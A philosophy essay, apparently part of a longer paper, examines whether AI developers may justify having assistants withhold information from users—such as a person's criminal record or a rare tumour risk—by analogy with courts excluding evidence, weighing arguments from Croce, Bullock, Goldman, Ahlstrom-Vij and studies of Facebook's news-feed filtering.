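Withholding the man's record from the reader would be the clearest case of paternalism. The reader has nothing to decide, so the developer would be withholding it only to keep the reader's opinion accurate. A developer might instead want to protect the man from gossip, which would not be paternalism. But the man has no right to a stranger's good opinion comparable to his right to a fair trial, and newspapers are generally free to print his record anyway.

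The woman does have a decision to make, but it is her own business. She isn't imposing anything on the man by force, and if she overrates his record, he loses little more than a dinner. She could lose a great deal if an assistant hid something that mattered. A developer who withheld the record to give him a chance would be sacrificing her interests to his, even though he has no claim to her company. Public policy sometimes favours telling people in her position. Clare's Law, a scheme in England and Wales, lets people ask the police whether a partner has a history of abuse. Two burglaries are less alarming than abuse, but she can judge for herself whether they matter.

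The landlord resembles a recruiter whom Croce describes. Emma and Frank are choosing new employees, and Emma notices that Frank has become biased against women, so she gives him CVs that don't identify the applicants. Croce presents this as justified epistemic paternalism toward Frank. In a later paper, *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (2020), Croce renames the recruiters and adds in a note that even if it were wrong to interfere for the biased recruiter's own good, it might be right to do so for the applicants, who have a right to a fair assessment. I think this point is too important for a note, because the applicants are surely the main reason to hide the names.

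The man applying for the flat is in the same position as those applicants, so a developer that hid his record from the landlord could claim to be protecting him. But a burglary conviction, unlike an applicant's sex, has some bearing on the decision, and if the landlord gives it too little weight, the other tenants may be harmed. Somebody has to balance their interests against the man's, and legislatures sometimes do. New Jersey generally forbids landlords to ask about criminal records until they have made a conditional offer. The landlord knows about this restriction, and an applicant can complain if it is ignored. A developer that programmed an assistant to respect that law would have something close to the judge's justification. If it instead hid records on its own initiative, it would still be protecting the man, but nobody would have authorized it to decide how much risk the other tenants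 should bear.

Voters impose their decisions on everyone, including people who voted the other way. Brennan therefore argues that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, just as defendants have a right to a competent jury. He concludes that only people who can show some competence should vote. He allows that this might also be unjust, but less so than letting everyone vote. A developer who agreed with him might think that hiding the record from voters protects the public the way excluding evidence protects a defendant.

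The argument from juries to electorates is open to doubt. A court can question a few dozen people and send the biased ones home, but testing a whole electorate would cost far more, and whoever wrote the test could rig it. Even if Brennan is right, he wants to keep incompetent people from voting, not to keep facts from those who vote, and one of his examples of a bad electorate is an ignorant one. No one has the authority to tell voters which facts are irrelevant, either. The law fixes what a jury must decide, whereas each voter may decide whether a candidate's old burglary matters more than his housing policy. A developer who made that choice for voters would be interfering in the election, and might have an interest in who wins. So protecting other people is not enough to justify withholding information as a court does.

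The juror is the only one of the five to whom the courtroom justification applies directly. If she mentions that she is on the man's jury, the assistant should decline to look him up. Its developer doesn't need a view on how she would weigh his record, because the court has already decided what evidence she may see.

The assistant can also tell the juror that it is declining without revealing anything, which it couldn't do in the headache case. If it declines before searching, she learns nothing about the man's record, because it would decline in the same words if his record were clean. It could add that she is free to look him up after the trial. If she doesn't say that she is a juror, the assistant can't distinguish her from the newspaper reader. If it refused to discuss anyone on trial, it would withhold the information from thousands of readers to keep it from twelve jurors.

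### Bullock's argument from autonomy

In the cases of the reader, the woman and the man with the headache, a developer could drop the comparison with courts and argue that it is good for people to have accurate beliefs. Bullock argues that this doesn't justify interfering with people, whatever kind of good the developer has in mind.

If accurate beliefs are good because they make people's lives go better, then anyone who accepts epistemic paternalism should sometimes prefer to leave people with false beliefs, which can also make life go better. Bullock points out that a placebo can relieve a patient who believes in it, and that warning patients about a drug's side effects can bring those side effects on. Suppose a developer has its assistant leave tumours out of an answer to a man asking about his headache, because worry is bad for him. It might be even better for him if the assistant said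 the headache was certainly harmless, but a developer trying to make users better informed would probably not want that.

Suppose instead that accurate beliefs are valuable in themselves, even when they do nothing for a person's wellbeing. Bullock tests this with the sleeper and the physics lectures. The sleeper learns from the lectures, but she has no interest in physics and the facts make no difference to her life. The interference is then justified only if the gain in knowledge outweighs her authority over whether others interfere with her, and Bullock thinks it plainly doesn't. Bullock offers this as an intuition rather than a proof, and says that anyone who disagrees needs to explain why it is mistaken.

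The objection from autonomy counts against the headache filter, because a person's own headache is a very private matter. It doesn't count against the judge, since a verdict is not the juror's private business. Premise 5 is that filtering for the sake of the user's own beliefs protects nobody else. The closer that premise is to being true, the stronger the objection becomes.

Still, the sleeper differs from the man with the headache in two ways that help the developer's case. Someone put physics into her head without her asking, whereas he asked a question, and any answer to it leaves something out. She also doesn't care about what she learned, so there was little to weigh against her autonomy. He cares a great deal about what is wrong with him, and a more accurate belief about that might be worth a slight interference.

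But the filter is also harder to defend because the user asked, since the developer could have the assistant ask him how much he wants to know. Unlike the judge, the assistant can ask this without revealing what it might leave out.

### Goldman's test outside the courtroom

Goldman's test depends only on the effect on true belief, so it applies equally where there is no defendant. If he is right, premise 4 is false, and a developer can use the same justification as a judge by showing that filtering makes users' beliefs more accurate.

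The headache filter might pass that test. Take the invented figures from before, on which the chance of a tumour is 1 in 1,000 and a man who hears about tumours panics and puts it at 0.10. Add a third answer, which mentions tumours, says how rare they are and leaves him at 0.01. The table gives the average squared error across everyone who asks, including the few who do have tumours:

| What the assistant does | User's credence in a tumour | Average squared error |
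|---|---|---|
| Leaves out tumours | 0 | 0.0010 |
| Mentions them without explanation | 0.10 | 0.0108 |
| Mentions them and explains the risk | 0.01 | 0.0011 |

The filter does about ten times better than the bare mention, but hardly better than the explanation. Choosing the filter for such a tiny gain would be odd, because it gives people who do have tumours no reason to see a doctor. Goldman's test measures only beliefs, so it leaves out that harm. Even when the test favours filtering, the decision should also depend on other considerations.

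An assistant also has better alternatives to withholding than a judge has. A judge can instruct jurors on how to use a criminal record, but she can't ask each of them how they understood the instruction. An assistant can ask the man how likely he now thinks a tumour is, and correct him if he says one in ten. So to meet Goldman's standard, a developer would have to show that withholding works better than explaining, not just better than saying "brain tumour" without explanation.

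Goldman was also wary of powerful institutions. Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, quotes his remark that "there are historical reasons for being very cautious about state control of information", and builds on it in an argument about misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic. Policies of removing false stories and banning the people who spread them seem to work, but only governments and large companies can carry them out on a wide enough scale. Aird argues that whoever does so should be well placed to serve the epistemic interests of the people affected, and that these institutions aren't. He mentions a whistleblower's report that Facebook knew its algorithm was radicalising users and didn't fix it, and notes that companies have duties to their shareholders. He concludes that such policies can't be used.

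That conclusion is too strong. His examples show that companies and governments often serve people's epistemic interests badly, which is a reason to have someone check their work rather than to rule out every policy. But his worry applies to AI developers. Unlike a judge, an AI company needs people to come back, and a reassuring answer may please users more than an accurate one. So a developer who relied on Goldman's test would need evidence from someone with no stake in the result.

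### Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't require a third party either. His burden-of-proof condition requires evidence that everyone very probably benefits from the interference, and his alignment condition requires that moral and practical reasons not oppose it. To meet the alignment condition, the interferer only has to work out whether each reason favors or opposes the interference, not how much it weighs.

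It is unclear whether the headache filter meets the burden-of-proof condition. If a million people ask, about 1,000 of them have tumours, and the filter makes their beliefs less accurate, so almost certainly not everyone benefits. A more generous reading requires only that each person is very likely to benefit. The filter might pass on that reading, since 999 in 1,000 users have no tumour, but only if everyone would panic on hearing that a tumour was possible. If one user in five would take the news calmly, the filter only hides a possibility from those users, and it fails even on the generous reading. A developer would need evidence about different sorts of users, and a filter that applied only to those the evidence showed it would help.

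The filter is less likely to meet the alignment condition, because it would lead some people with tumours to see a doctor later, which is a strong practical reason against it. Bullock adds that there is always at least one reason against direct epistemic paternalism, which is the person's claim to decide whether others interfere with her. If Bullock is right, the alignment condition rules out all direct epistemic paternalism.

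Bullock thinks this makes the condition too strict. She imagines Daphne, who is pregnant and fears that her child will have Tay-Sachs disease. Daphne has had a genetic test but has decided not to learn the result, which her doctor knows is good. Telling her would override her decision, but it would probably be justified because the benefits outweigh that harm. Ahlstrom-Vij concedes that such exceptions exist but thinks they are unusual. If Bullock is right, we have to weigh the reasons after all, and the developer must again show that a more accurate belief about tumours matters more than the man's say in the matter.

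The alignment condition is easier to meet in the courtroom, at least if Bullock's claim about personal sovereignty doesn't cover verdicts. A judge who thinks a record would mislead the jurors also has a moral reason to exclude it, because an innocent man might go to prison. So the risk to the defendant can make exclusion easier to justify, even on an account that never mentions third parties.

Ahlstrom-Vij also imagines a government with enough control over the news media and schools to remove all misleading information. He says this might greatly improve people's beliefs, but we might have very strong reasons against letting any government have such control. A single judge has far less power than that. The developer of an assistant that many people rely on for most of their questions would have somewhat more power than a judge, and each new filter would add a little.

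### Croce on authority and autonomy

Croce argues that expertise alone doesn't entitle someone to interfere, as his forgetful mathematician showed. On his account, she must be better placed than the other person on the matter in question, even if only because she lacks his bias. She must reach her judgement through her own competence, not luck, and have abilities that help her understand what he needs, such as intellectual empathy and practical wisdom. She should then help him achieve what is epistemically better for him, as long as the balance of reasons permits it.

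Judges don't fit this description very well, because they know little about individual jurors, and the rulemakers behind Rule 404(b) know nothing about them. An assistant that has talked with a man for months might have a better idea of how he reacts to medical news. Croce argues that groups and institutions can also be entitled to interfere, so a developer could claim the entitlement without first showing that software can have empathy. But the developer would have to give up uniform rules, because leaving tumours out of everyone's answer on the grounds that the average user panics ignores what each person needs.

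An assistant would also have to consider how leaving things out affects trust. In another version of the recruiting example, Frank is suspicious and will trust Emma less if she hides the names, and Croce judges that she isn't justified in hiding them. A user who discovers that an assistant didn't mention tumours may wonder what else it leaves out, and may stop believing it when it says that something is harmless. A juror who discovers an exclusion may be annoyed with the judge, but doesn't have to rely on the judge for advice later.

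Croce has a separate answer to Bullock's argument about autonomy. If autonomy is the right to decide one's own affairs, epistemic paternalism violates it. But we can also think of autonomy as a condition that people achieve to different degrees, and that involves good judgement as well as freedom from interference. On that view, an interference can override someone's wishes and still leave her more autonomous.

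His example is Sarah, who grew up in a village where everyone believed conspiracy theories about the CIA. She moves to a city and asks her friend Mary never to talk about the government. Mary invites her to dinner and shows her evidence against the theories, along with articles on how closed communities sustain such beliefs. Croce thinks Mary is justified, even if the evidence makes Sarah's life more miserable, because Sarah is now better able to run her own life. The lectures to the sleeper remain unjustified, since knowing quantum mechanics doesn't make her more autonomous.

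This answer to Bullock is little help to a developer who wants to withhold information. Mary interferes by telling Sarah more, not less. A filtered answer leaves the man with the headache just as likely to panic about rare diseases, whereas an explanation of the risk might help him with his next headache. Withholding can build judgement when a teacher keeps back a solution so that a student will work it out. Croce's argument could apply to an assistant that did this, but the assistant would have to give the user something to work with and eventually let him check his answer.

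### What Facebook's filter shows

In 2019, Facebook began to rank some websites lower in users' news feeds. It compared how much of a site's traffic came from Facebook with how much came from the rest of the internet, on the theory that a site popular only on Facebook was probably of low quality. In *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020) argue that this was epistemic paternalism and that it was permissible.

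They define paternalism more broadly than Ahlstrom-Vij does. On their definition, you act paternalistically if you act regardless of what people want because you think it may make them epistemically better off, even if you don't interfere with anyone's freedom. They then ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the company's policy. They conclude that nobody could, because users could still post what they liked and follow whom they liked, and the company had been open about its campaign against fake news.

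Castro and colleagues contrast this with an experiment that Facebook ran for a week in 2012. Facebook hid some of the cheerful or gloomy posts from 689,003 people, without telling them, to see whether their own moods would change. Castro and colleagues think this was wrong, mainly because Facebook used people without giving them a chance to agree. The contrast matters to a developer who wants to meet Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof, since the obvious way to find out whether a filter helps is to try it on some users and not others. Castro and colleagues don't object to ordinary tests that compare two versions of a product that a company might really adopt. But hiding a possible illness from half of the people who ask about it could harm them, so a developer should find volunteers.

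The defence of Facebook does not easily extend to the headache filter. Facebook moved unreliable websites further down a feed that it was already arranging, whereas the headache filter removes a true and relevant possibility from the answer to a direct question. The man could reasonably object to that, especially if nobody told him about it. He would have less reason to object if the assistant put tumours at the end of the list, or said that the list covered only common causes and offered the rest. The defence therefore gives some support to filters that are open and leave the information easy to get.

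It also relies partly on protecting other people. Castro and colleagues mention that measles had returned to the United States, and that the sharing of fake news on Facebook fell by about 75 per cent after an earlier ban on advertising it. They say that people who fall ill because others refuse vaccines are among those with a strong claim against inaction by Facebook. Those people are in much the same position as the defendant.

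### When private beliefs affect other people

The vaccine example suggests a more general reply to premise 5, that few beliefs affect only the person who holds them. Even the man with the headache might insist on a scan and delay one for someone who needs it more. That effect is small and uncertain for any one user, but a developer makes rules for everyone who asks. If 100,000 people panic and one in twenty gets an unnecessary scan, other patients lose 5,000 appointments. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for a single conversation than for a policy.

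The harms of withholding add up in the same way. A filter gives everyone the same incomplete list, including the 1,000 people in a million who have tumours, whereas juries hear different evidence and make different mistakes.

A developer who relies on these effects also changes the reason for the filter. The developer is now withholding information to protect other patients, as it would withhold help with a chemical weapon. The harm principle may support that if the harm is serious enough and the filter prevents it, but this doesn't justify filtering for the sake of the user's own beliefs. The filter would also have to be the best way to protect the other patients, which seems unlikely here. Telling a worried man which symptoms call for a scan would probably be a better way to keep him from having one he doesn't need.
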